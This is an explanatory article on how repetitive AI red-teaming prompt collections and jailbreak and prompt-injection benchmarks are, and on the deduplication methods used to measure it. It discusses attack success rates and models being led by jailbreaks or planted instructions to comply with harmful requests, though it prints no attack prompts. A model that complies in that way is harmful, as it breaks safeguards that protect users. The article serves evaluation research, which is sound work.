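# Redundancy and marginal information in large AI red-teaming prompt collections

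## What is a red-teaming prompt collection, and when is a prompt in it redundant?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The practice comes from military war games, in which one team played the enemy, and later spread to computer security. Since about 2022, AI developers and outside researchers have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker usually sends the model a piece of text, called a prompt, asking for something it should refuse or trying to lead it into misbehaving. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse sets of such prompts, and 20 of them saw their work as searching a space of possible text far too large to cover.

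A red-teaming prompt collection is a set of prompts assembled to test whether a model behaves unsafely. It may be a published benchmark, meaning a fixed test that anybody can run on a new model, or a log of attacks that people tried. Collections can hold anywhere from a hundred prompts to hundreds of thousands. In the large ones, many prompts differ by only a few words, ask for the same thing, or succeed against exactly the same models. Whether such a prompt is redundant depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

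### From a prompt to a failure rate

A prompt becomes a test only when it comes with a rule for scoring the response. The prompt and rule together are an item, and the person or program that applies the rule is the judge. The crudest judge is a program that searches the response for certain words. One interviewee who used such a program warned that it gives many false positives and false negatives. Other judges are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, or general language models that read the response and give a verdict. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has a separate scoring rubric for each of its 500 prompts. If the model being tested can act on a computer, a program can check afterwards whether the forbidden action took place. Most interviewees trusted human judges more than machines, but one who helped run a competition with over two million chats said reading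 them all was infeasible.

With every response scored, the failure rate follows:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{number of items with an unsafe response}}{\text{number of items}}$$

Much of the literature calls this the attack success rate. *SHARD* (2026), for example, defines it as the fraction of harmful requests a model complies with, and measures it on the 400 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. A model that complied with 20 of them would have a failure rate of 5%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, of which 166 use a pass-or-fail proportion like this as their main or only result. A model can score zero by refusing everything, so some collections test for over-refusal instead, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and that the model should help with.

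The figure is only as reliable as the judge. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two language-model judges from different developers. Their results had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.356 on compliance with harmful requests for borderline responses. Some responses are hard for anyone to score, such as those that refuse at first and then comply, or those that give instructions that sound dangerous but are useless. The same judge's verdict can also change with the description of the harmful behaviour it is given. When Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, rejudged identical responses using different descriptions, measured attack success changed.

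Benchmarks also count successful attacks differently. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that some versions of attack success rate count every success, some count successes only once per attack strategy, and some grade them by severity. Counting once per strategy treats repeat successes with the same strategy as redundant, but a reader who sees only the percentage will not notice this.

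A model's failure rate can be much higher per scenario than per attempt, because an attacker may try each scenario many times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 87% of the time.

### Where the prompts come from

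Experts write the most expensive prompts. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads while doing a task), seven hired specialists worked 144 hours for about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model, at a cost of roughly $52 per success. Crowds write more prompts at a lower cost per prompt. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' comparison lists about 38,000 human-written entries for a 2022 collection from the AI company Anthropic, one of the early large collections.

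Public competitions have since far exceeded that. The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which anyone can attack anonymised models for prize money. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new round with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. In the November 2026 challenge alone, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks (2.8% of attempts).

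These counts of attempts and successes are a poor measure of variety. In an earlier challenge, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but all of them targeted 44 harmful behaviours, an average of about 1,400 successes per behaviour across 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on another competition, with 464 participants, and gives its totals after removing duplicates: 271,588 chats and 8,648 successful attacks. The organisers removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and behaviour, so prompts that differ by a single comma are still counted separately.

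Machines can produce prompts even faster. The simplest method is to use a template, a text with a slot for the request. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) presents 43,090 items made this way. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) presents 114,000 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) made with 912 strategies from 125 seed requests. Since 912 times 125 is exactly 114,000, each strategy appears to have been applied once to each request. The same paper lists an older collection, WildJailbreak, at 262,000 samples. Trained attack models also adapt to each response. Gray Swan built one of these, the automated attacker in the Beam report.

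Finally, people pool existing collections. Hong and colleagues merged 48 sources into a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts. Pooled sources may overlap a good deal, because ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing collections and many newer benchmarks derive from the same few older ones. When Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched a public repository for red-teaming datasets, they stopped after the first hundred results because later results included many copies of earlier ones.

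Smaller collections also contain repetition. *FUSE* (2026) estimates that one of its own 200-query test sets has 162 effectively unique queries, and *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found groups of near-identical entries in two of the most widely used benchmarks. One interviewee complained that BeaverTails, another popular dataset, lists more than a hundred harmful actions but that most are the same action reworded.

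### Three kinds of overlap in one small table

Suppose an evaluator gives six items to four models and scores each response 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The scores form a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The matrix below is an invented example.

| Model | 1: fake bank email | 2: the same request, a few words changed | 3: forged doctor's note | 4: threatening letter | 5: counterfeit tickets | 6: order hidden in a web page | Failure rate |
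|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 (17%) |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 (50%) |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 (50%) |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6/6 (100%) |

Items 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, which means that their texts differ only slightly by some stated measure and threshold. Such overlap, in wording or meaning, is called textual redundancy. But their columns differ, because model B refuses item 1 and complies with item 2, while model C does the opposite. With both items in the collection, B and C have the same failure rate. If an evaluator deleted item 2 as a duplicate, the failure rates would be 40% for B and 60% for C, and the evaluator would report that B is the safer model.

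Items 3 and 4, a forged doctor's note and a threatening letter, are the reverse case. They share hardly any words, and no comparison of their texts would group them, but the same three models pass both and the same one fails both. This is behavioural redundancy, meaning that anyone who had seen column 3 could have filled in column 4 without running item 4.

Four models are far too few to establish this, because columns this short often match by luck. A longer column helps only if the models in it are varied. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and ran each of them 20 times on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, so that each cell of their matrix held a rate instead of a single 0 or 1. Two models that shared the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training, on general text) and differed only in the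 random ordering of the later safety training failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. When the pretraining runs differed only in their random seed, with the same data and the same safety training, the correlation fell to 0.811. Whether two prompts are behaviourally redundant therefore depends on which models are tested, and prompts that look interchangeable on one family of models may produce different results on another.

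Whole benchmarks can also overlap. If items 1 to 3 form one benchmark and items 4 to 6 another, both rank A first, B and C tied behind it, and D last, although items 3 and 4 are the only pair across the two benchmarks with matching columns. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which covers tests for robots and similar systems, defines a benchmark as redundant when adding it contributes little new information. According to the paper, averaging over redundant benchmarks gives too much weight to whatever they all measure.

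Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) report a real pair of this kind in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, to place each model on a scale for each benchmark. The models' positions on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Benchmarks that rank models in a similar order can still give different failure rates, as in the invented table, where model A fails none of the prompts in the first benchmark and a third of those in the second.

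### What one more prompt adds

Marginal information is the amount by which one more item reduces uncertainty about a stated question, given the items already used. An evaluator learns something from item 4 if it comes first but much less if item 3 came before it, and how much less depends on the question. Evaluators use prompt collections mainly to estimate a failure rate, rank models, find new failures and train a defence.

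Items 3 and 5 are enough to rank the four models. A passes both, B and C pass one each, and D passes neither, which is the same order that all six items give. Item 6 doesn't help rank them because every model fails it. For the same reason, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items that all models answered alike. They also dropped unanswered items, and together these removals reduced their data from 5,255 items to 5,067.

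Item 6 is the most valuable item in the table for finding failures, because it is the only one that model A fails. Without it, A's developer would see five safe responses out of five and might well release the model. This pattern probably also occurs outside our invented example. NIST, the US standards institute, reports from competition data that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way around. Prompts that break the strongest model will therefore tend to break the rest as well, which makes them useless for ranking the models.

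Items 3 and 4 also look different to someone searching for failures. Their columns are identical, but model D's developer learns from them that the model will both forge a note and write a threat, which are two problems to fix. Matching columns show that the same models fail, but not whether they fail in the same way or for the same reason. An evaluator can also find only the failures that some prompt tests for. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as testing only risks that were known and defined in advance, and only two as testing for entirely unforeseen ones.

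The meaning of an estimated failure rate also depends on which requests the collection is supposed to represent. Items 1 and 2 give fake bank emails a third of the weight in every model's score. If a third of the harmful requests a model receives in use were of that kind, the repetition would be appropriate, and removing it would bias the estimate. Usually nobody has checked whether the proportions match. Yu and colleagues point out that raw refusal rates treat all categories of harm as equally common, while real requests differ in frequency by orders of magnitude between categories. The weight given to item 6 matters too, because that item raises model A's failure rate from zero to 17%.

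Large numbers of prompts seem most useful for training, because a developer can use successful attacks as examples of what the model should resist. The near-duplicate pair in the table could help with this, since model B refuses one version of the bank email and complies with the other, which suggests that its defence depends on the wording. But a thousand more rewordings may teach it little about anything else. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of training models against prompt injection, finds that collecting more successful attack strings does not necessarily make the trained model more robust. Part of its explanation is how automated attackers are rewarded. Two that it examines are rewarded for variety, but neither has a way to measure whether a new string uses a new strategy.

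## How much do existing collections repeat themselves and one another?

In one well-known collection, between 11% and 89% of prompts are repeats, depending on how similar two prompts must be to count. These figures measure textual redundancy, which matters most when estimating a failure rate, because each repeat gives the same request more weight in the result. When collections overlap, an evaluator who runs several of them may treat the results as independent evidence even though they come partly from the same requests.

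### AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench, the collection with the wide range, is a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests that a language model wrote. Golchin and Wetter turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise. They tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99 and repeated the analysis on 200 prompts from HarmBench.

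There is no agreed threshold for a high score, so they ran the same comparison on GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems unrelated to safety. A prompt in a larger set is more likely to have a close neighbour, so they drew random samples of 520 and 200 problems to match the sizes of the two safety collections.

| Collection | Prompts | Duplicated at a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | about 89% |
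| GSM8K sample | 520 | about 6% |
| HarmBench (standard part) | 200 | 16% |
| GSM8K sample | 200 | 3.5% |

Even at a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts have a near-identical partner, and over 11% do at 0.99.

These percentages overstate how many prompts an evaluator could delete, since both members of a pair count as duplicated but only one is surplus. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 prompts to 207, while HarmBench lost none. The 16% of HarmBench prompts that count as duplicated at 0.85, about 32 prompts, must therefore all have their closest match between 0.85 and 0.9. Whether they are repeats depends on the threshold chosen. The analysis excludes HarmBench's other 310 behaviours, which involve copyrighted text, images or a passage of background material.

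Another reason for caution about the scores is that many of these prompts open in the same way, for example by asking for a tutorial or step-by-step instructions. Golchin and Wetter's embeddings average over all the words in a prompt, so a shared opening can account for much of the similarity between short prompts. Embedding models also tend to place texts in a narrow range of directions, which gives even unrelated texts fairly high scores, and shared openings make this worse. To limit the effect, Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model tuned for clustering and for searching by meaning.

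That should help, but the GSM8K baseline doesn't fully control for the problem. GSM8K questions are short stories about different people and quantities, and they probably share fewer openings than requests for tutorials do. Some of the gap between 89% and 6% may therefore come from a common format. Harmless requests with the same openings would have made a better comparison.

Still, researchers who sorted AdvBench by what its prompts ask for also found heavy repetition. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 prompts, about 5% of the collection, that ask for bomb-making instructions. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, combined automated and manual comparison and were left with only 58 distinct behaviours, or about nine prompts for each. (This is close to the 11% of prompts, about 57, that are unique at 0.85, but only by coincidence.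 The 58 behaviours include one for every group of repeats, while the 57 prompts are those that belong to no group.)

The same procedure found 390 distinct behaviours in another team's set of 390, and 40 in a set of 40, so AdvBench looks atypical. Mazeika and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark, and deciding whether two requests are for the same behaviour takes judgement. But even a much more generous count would be far below AdvBench's 520 entries.

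Golchin and Wetter conclude that repetition makes models look safer than they are, but this is true only if models refuse the repeated requests more reliably than the rest, a condition they don't state. Repeating a request moves a model's overall failure rate towards its failure rate on that request. Models probably do refuse bomb-making requests more reliably, since developers have strong reasons to train against them, but repeating other requests could raise the overall failure rate.

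They also argue that one response per group is enough to test a model on that request. Mazeika and colleagues are less sure, and say that different phrasings of one request can be highly informative. They left rewordings out of their count only because they see rewording as the attacker's job, not the benchmark's. The two bank-email prompts in the invented table above show how phrasing could matter, since models B and C each failed a different one. Comparing texts cannot settle the disagreement because it does not measure how models respond.

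Repetition distorts results more when researchers test on only part of a collection. HarmBench's survey lists two attack papers that used 50 AdvBench prompts. A random sample of that size would contain two or three of the bomb requests on average, but some samples would have none and others would have five. Each request accounts for two percentage points of the failure rate. Golchin and Wetter warn that published results from such subsets may mislead for this reason.

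### Over 400,000 duplicates, mostly from two sources

Prompt injection datasets provide a much larger count. For *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets of injection attacks into a single corpus, PICorpus. They removed 423,876 of the 868,374 records (48.8%) as exact duplicates, which left 444,498. About 95% of the removed records came from two of the twenty sources, so the overall rate does not mean that half of a typical dataset is repetition. The last row of the table is calculated from the others by subtraction.

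| Source | Records before | Records after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 321,888 | 4,190 | 99% |
| SaTML CTF | 131,637 | 47,682 | 64% |
| The other eighteen datasets | 414,849 | 392,626 | 5% |

TaskTracker comes from research on using a model's internal activity to detect when an injected instruction has diverted it. Each distinct instruction appears about 77 times on average. This repetition may well be deliberate, since a detector has to recognise the same instruction in many different documents, and PICorpus records only the instruction, without the surrounding document. SaTML CTF is the log of a public competition, where people can submit the same text repeatedly. Repetition counts can therefore reflect either sensible dataset design or contestants' habits.

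Damianakis and Psounis also use "exact duplicate" in an unusual sense. They compared texts byte for byte, so one extra space made a record distinct. But where they could separate a reusable template from the request inside it, they compared only the templates, so two records with the same template and different requests counted as duplicates. This is reasonable for studying how attacks are built, but it may discard items that matter for estimating how often a model complies with different harmful requests.

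Many near-duplicates remained after a further pass to separate templates from requests. Of the corpus's 63,529 distinct templates, 58,866 (93%) came from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack an email assistant. The main set of labelled templates excludes these because near-duplicates would have dominated every count. Of the 4,663 templates from other sources, 2,000 belong to one benchmark, ASB, which combines five wrappers with 400 tool names. Byte-for-byte matching treats them as 2,000 different texts, although a human reader would soon notice the five patterns.

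The corpus also gives a rare direct count of copying between datasets. Of the 4,663 templates, which come from thirteen benchmarks, 556 (12%) appear in more than one dataset. But 542 of these are shared by TaskTracker and SEP, a benchmark of whether models can tell instructions from data. Only 14 templates appear in any other combination of datasets, so word-for-word copying seems to be rare apart from this one pair. The count would miss lightly edited copies and anything outside the corpus. Damianakis and Psounis included only datasets with one particular open licence, and they excluded benchmarks that simply list harmful requests, such as AdvBench. The largest logs are not public. The security company Lakera holds over 40 million submissions to its game Gandalf, and outsiders cannot check how repetitive they are.

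### Requests that pass from one benchmark to the next

Benchmark developers borrow harmful requests from one another more openly. Three widely used benchmarks appeared in 2024, and their developers describe the sources of each.

| Benchmark | Size | Origin of the requests |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 | 200 modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge; 310 of other types |
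| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from the same competition or HarmBench, 55 new |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | about 10% from AdvBench, 10% from a collection called DAN, 10% from other earlier work, 70% new |

A prompt modelled on an earlier one is not necessarily a copy of it. Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's behaviours by hand, using a summary of four AI companies' usage policies as a guide, and do not report how many match an AdvBench request. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) say in *JailbreakBench* that an earlier list of harmful topics inspired many of the subjects of its new entries.

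Second-hand descriptions can hide overlap between collections. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen prompt collections about malicious code, describes JailbreakBench as deduplicated against AdvBench and HarmBench. That cannot be true of the 45 JailbreakBench requests that Chao and colleagues took from earlier datasets.

A benchmark can contain no internal repeats and still share nearly half its content with older ones. Chao and colleagues made sure that every behaviour in JailbreakBench was unique, and Souly and colleagues checked that the prompts in StrongREJECT were distinct. But an evaluator who ran both JailbreakBench and HarmBench could be testing up to 27 requests twice, and the two failure rates would agree partly for that reason. When Golchin and Wetter tested models on both AdvBench and StrongREJECT, they avoided this by leaving out the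 25 StrongREJECT prompts (8% of the total) that came directly from AdvBench.

Golchin and Wetter count over 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of four main derivatives. Many of those papers will only have mentioned the benchmarks, so the figure is a poor measure of how often researchers have run the prompts.

The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues help explain why researchers reuse the same sources. Some had few datasets to choose from when they started. Another chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed fair comparisons. This is a good reason to reuse a dataset for ranking attacks or models, but a weaker reason to trust the failure rate itself. One interviewee who had drawn requests from AdvBench complained that many of its prompts differed only superficially.

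People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm too. One interviewee, drawing on an existing dataset, chose mostly requests for illegal advice and fewer for fake news about celebrities, which seemed less serious, so the new dataset covered a narrower range than the old one. Another considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks. Interviewees rarely questioned the categories they inherited, although one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench after disagreeing with how they were labelled. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so AI companies may not share these habits when they build private collections.

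### Different topics in five other benchmarks

Other evidence suggests that collections differ from one another. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) pooled prompts from five recent collections: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company Gretel. They embedded each prompt, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and clustered them. Six clusters fitted best, with themes such as self-harm, illegal weapons and privacy. The benchmarks emphasized different themes. Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy, for example, while WildGuardMix had more about self-harm.

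To measure how cleanly the clusters separate, the authors used the silhouette score. For each prompt *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster, and *b*(*i*) its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

The map's overall score is the average of the scores for all its prompts. It can range from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the clusters overlap. Bennion and colleagues obtained 0.470, the score of a prompt that is roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster.

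That is a moderate separation, and the method tends to produce a high figure. The authors tried two embedding models, two distance measures and two ways of flattening the embeddings, then chose one of the highest-scoring combinations. They also measured distances after flattening, which tends to pull neighbouring points together. Damianakis and Psounis used the same clustering method on their templates without flattening the embeddings, and got silhouette scores of only 0.09 to 0.12. The figures are not directly comparable, because Damianakis and Psounis had different prompts and many more clusters.

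More importantly, the clusters are topics, not benchmarks. A score of 0.470 means that prompts on different topics, such as self-harm and weapons, lie apart, which would be true even if all five benchmarks contained the same prompts. Adding a second copy of every prompt would raise the score slightly, because each prompt would then have a neighbour in its own cluster at distance zero. The evidence that the benchmarks differ comes from how their prompts are spread over the six topics. Each benchmark could still contain plenty of repetition, such as the reworded actions that one interviewee noticed in BeaverTails. The results also do not contradict the findings on AdvBench and its descendants, since none of those is among the five.

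Differences in style may also exaggerate the separation. The median prompt is 55 to 136 characters long in AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate but over 700 in the other two, and Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their results. PICorpus shows that such an effect can be strong. Damianakis and Psounis labelled each of their 4,663 templates with the techniques it uses, then clustered the templates with an embedding model instructed to represent strategy and ignore topic. Two templates with the same techniques fell into the same cluster 97.8% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones. Prompts from different collections can therefore have very different embeddings even when they work in the same way.

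## How are duplicate prompts found?

The number of duplicates found in a collection depends on the matching method. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies two methods to the same 13,197 messages from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Matching identical text identifies 5.81% of the messages as duplicates, while comparing overlapping word sequences identifies 31.32%. Other methods try to match prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Looser methods catch more duplicates but also merge more prompts that are not duplicates. Wrongly deleting a prompt is the most harmful error for someone looking for new failures, whereas someone estimating a failure rate mainly needs each request to have the right weight.

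### Identical text and shared templates

The simplest method is exact matching. A program first normalises each prompt, for example by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that identical texts always share and different texts almost never do. The program keeps only the first prompt with each hash. "Write a poem about autumn." and "write a poem about autumn" match after normalisation, but "Write me a poem about autumn" does not match either. Each prompt needs only one look-up, so this is fast even for millions of prompts.

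Which items count as duplicates depends on what goes into the fingerprint. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, usually hashes an instruction together with its answer, so an instruction with two different answers is kept twice. In a red-teaming collection, an item is a prompt plus a scoring rule, so a program that hashes only the prompt will delete a real test when two items share a prompt but have different rules. Normalising can also erase real differences when spacing or unusual characters are part of what a prompt tests. The byte-for-byte matching that Damianakis and Psounis used avoids this risk.

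Exact matching works better on collections built from templates if the program first separates the template from the request. "Explain tides to a five-year-old" and "Explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old" are different texts, but they become identical once a placeholder replaces the topic. The program can then hash the templates and the requests separately. The collection of 114,000 jailbreaks described earlier would reduce to 912 templates and 125 requests if each of its strategies were a fixed template. Whether an evaluator should look for repeated templates or repeated requests depends on the purpose.

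### Overlapping word sequences

Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of how much two texts overlap. A common method lists every sequence of, say, three consecutive words in each text. The Jaccard similarity of the two lists *A* and *B* is the number of distinct sequences that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The eleven words of the request "please write a short poem about the sea in early winter" form nine three-word sequences. Changing "winter" to "spring" alters only the last sequence, so the two versions share eight of ten distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.8. Changing "poem" to "story" alters three sequences, because the word is in the middle, and the similarity drops to 6/12, or 0.5. "Compose some verses on a wintry ocean" shares no sequence with the original and scores 0, although it asks for nearly the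 same thing.

Developers use sequences of very different lengths. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of training models to reason, uses the longest sequences here to check whether its own material also appears in a public training set.

| Source | Sequence length | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *CuratorKIT* (default setting) | 3 characters | 0.85 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 7 characters | 0.95 |
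| *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 3 words | 0.90 |
| *INFUSER* | 13 words | 0.80 |

These thresholds are not comparable. With three-word sequences, a text needs at least 29 words to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 after one word in the middle changes. With 13-word sequences, it needs at least 129. The eleven-word request about the sea has no 13-word sequences, which makes long sequences of little use for single-sentence red-teaming prompts. *INFUSER* reports no matches among 2,152,111 training examples but notes that its settings are deliberately insensitive to paraphrase, so the result rules out little beyond near-verbatim copies.

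### Comparing millions of prompts without checking every pair

The 445,752 pooled jailbreak prompts described earlier form about 99 billion pairs. To avoid comparing them all, developers usually combine MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing.

MinHash replaces each text with a short list of numbers. The program applies a hash function to every word sequence, giving it an effectively random number that is the same wherever the sequence appears, and keeps the smallest number from each text. Two texts have the same smallest number if the lowest-numbered of all their sequences is in both. The winter and spring requests have ten different sequences between them and share eight, so the probability of this is 0.8, which is their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, for instance, 100 different hash functions, so each text has a list of 100 numbers. The proportion of positions at which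 two lists agree estimates the texts' similarity.

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) then finds pairs that are likely to be similar. The program cuts each list into *b* bands of *r* numbers (usually called rows) and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. It can find such pairs by look-up, as in exact matching. If the similarity of two texts is *s*, they agree on a whole band with probability $s^r$. The probability that they fail to agree on any of the *b* bands is $(1-s^r)^b$, so the probability that the program compares them is

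$$P = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of 5 rows and a similarity of 0.8, $s^r$ is about 0.328. The probability of missing the pair is $0.672^{20}$, or about 0.0004, so the program catches 99.96% of such pairs. Splitting the same 100 numbers into 10 bands of 10 gives quite different results.

| Similarity | Compared, 20 bands of 5 | Compared, 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 1% |
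| 0.6 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 68% |

The first setting wastes time on many dissimilar pairs, while the second misses about a third of the pairs at 0.8. Developers who choose the first can calculate the exact similarity of each pair LSH finds and reject those below the threshold, as in the Beam report. This removes false matches but cannot recover pairs the program never compared.

The Beam report lists other things this method misses, including paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents. *INFUSER* partly addresses the last of these by also measuring containment, the proportion of one text's sequences that appear in the other. Containment stays high when a long document includes all of a short text.

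In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used MinHash and LSH to remove near-duplicates from safety prompts drawn from seven sources, including WildChat, BeaverTails, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. The paper examines whether models write harmful content in their visible reasoning even when the final answer is safe. They removed near-duplicates so that repeated prompts and lightly edited templates would not give some sources or styles too much weight. About 43,000 prompts remained, including 2,000 set aside as a test set. Their description of this step doesn't give the threshold or the number of prompts removed, so readers can't tell how strict it was.

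Paraphrases that survived the filter could have ended up on both sides of that split, which would make the test easier than it looks. Li and colleagues drew a second test set from four other sources to see whether their results held for unfamiliar prompts, and it may have a similar problem. One of the four is AdvBench, and both JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT include requests taken from it. Unless the program also compared the two pools, some of the unfamiliar prompts closely resembled prompts in the main pool.

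### Similar meaning

Embeddings can catch paraphrases that share few words. The usual score is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *u* and *v* is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. A good embedding model should place "Compose some verses on a wintry ocean" close to a request for a poem about the sea in winter, although the two share no three-word sequence.

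*Fine-T2I* (2026), which presents a collection of image-generation prompts, gives another reason to prefer embeddings. Prompts written by a language model often share phrasing but differ in an important detail, so a word-overlap comparison may wrongly count them as duplicates. Embeddings reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because shared openings also make embeddings more similar, as the AdvBench results showed.

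Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, give an unusually full account of embedding-based removal. Their benchmark tests whether chatbots flatter users, claim human experiences or encourage dependence. They searched WildChat for messages that had led ChatGPT to do such things, using a separate filter for each behaviour, and ended up with 1,047 candidates. They then removed duplicates in three steps:

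1. If several filters had picked out the same message, they kept one copy and gave it all the labels.
2. A program went through the remaining messages in a fixed order and compared each with those it had already accepted. If the cosine similarity to any of them was 0.85 or more, it removed the new message as a duplicate of the first one that matched. Otherwise it accepted the message.
3. People reviewed the 368 messages that were left and removed 46 more, because they were not in English or were near-duplicates that the program had missed.

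That left 322 messages. The drop from 1,047 to 368 overstates how much users repeat themselves, because part of it comes from counting the same message under several filters. The manual review could catch copies that filtering had missed, but not distinct messages removed by mistake, because reviewers read only the messages that remained.

### How the threshold, the order and the choice of copy change the result

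There is no agreed similarity threshold, so developers choose one to suit the purpose of the removal. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a study of training models to check factual claims, first removes near-duplicates with MinHash and then uses two cosine thresholds. Within the training data, it removes a claim if its similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.70, because variety matters more than losing a few examples. It removes a training claim to keep test material out of the training data only if the claim's similarity to a test claim is at least 0.90 or MinHash matches the two. The 0.90 threshold is debatable, since a training claim with a similarity of 0.85 to a test claim could still make the test easier.

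One could also choose the threshold that yields a target share of unique prompts. Golchin and Wetter suggest that 85% of the prompts in a well-designed collection should be unique, and AdvBench reaches that level only at a threshold of 0.99. But this target is as arbitrary as a threshold. A more direct approach is to have people read a sample of pairs that score near the proposed threshold and judge how many are really copies.

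Even with a fixed threshold, the order of the prompts can change the result. Suppose a collection contains these three requests, with invented similarity scores and a threshold of 0.85:

- A: "Suggest a birthday present for my brother"
- B: "Suggest a birthday present for my brother, who likes cooking"
- C: "Suggest a present for someone who likes cooking"

Prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.88, B and C have 0.87, and A and C have 0.78. A program that starts with A keeps it, removes B, and then keeps C because B is no longer there to compare it with. If the program starts with B, it removes both A and C, leaving one prompt instead of two.

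Some programs put prompts in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them. The order in which prompts are processed then makes no difference, but if A matches B and B matches C, A and C end up together even if they do not match each other. The first and last prompts in a long chain may have almost nothing in common. This is a particular risk with competition logs, because contestants often edit their last attempt and try again. A stricter rule requires every prompt in a group to match every other. This prevents such chains, but B could then go with either A or C, and the program needs a way to choose.

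The choice of which copy to keep can also affect later analysis. Damianakis and Psounis ranked their twenty sources, putting curated and human-written datasets ahead of competition logs and large machine-generated ones. They kept the copy from the highest-ranked source because it usually came with a better description. Keeping these copies makes sense for a reference corpus, but it understates the size of low-ranked sources and how much they overlap with others. They avoided this problem for templates that appear in several datasets by recording every source.

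### Clustering and a test with planted duplicates

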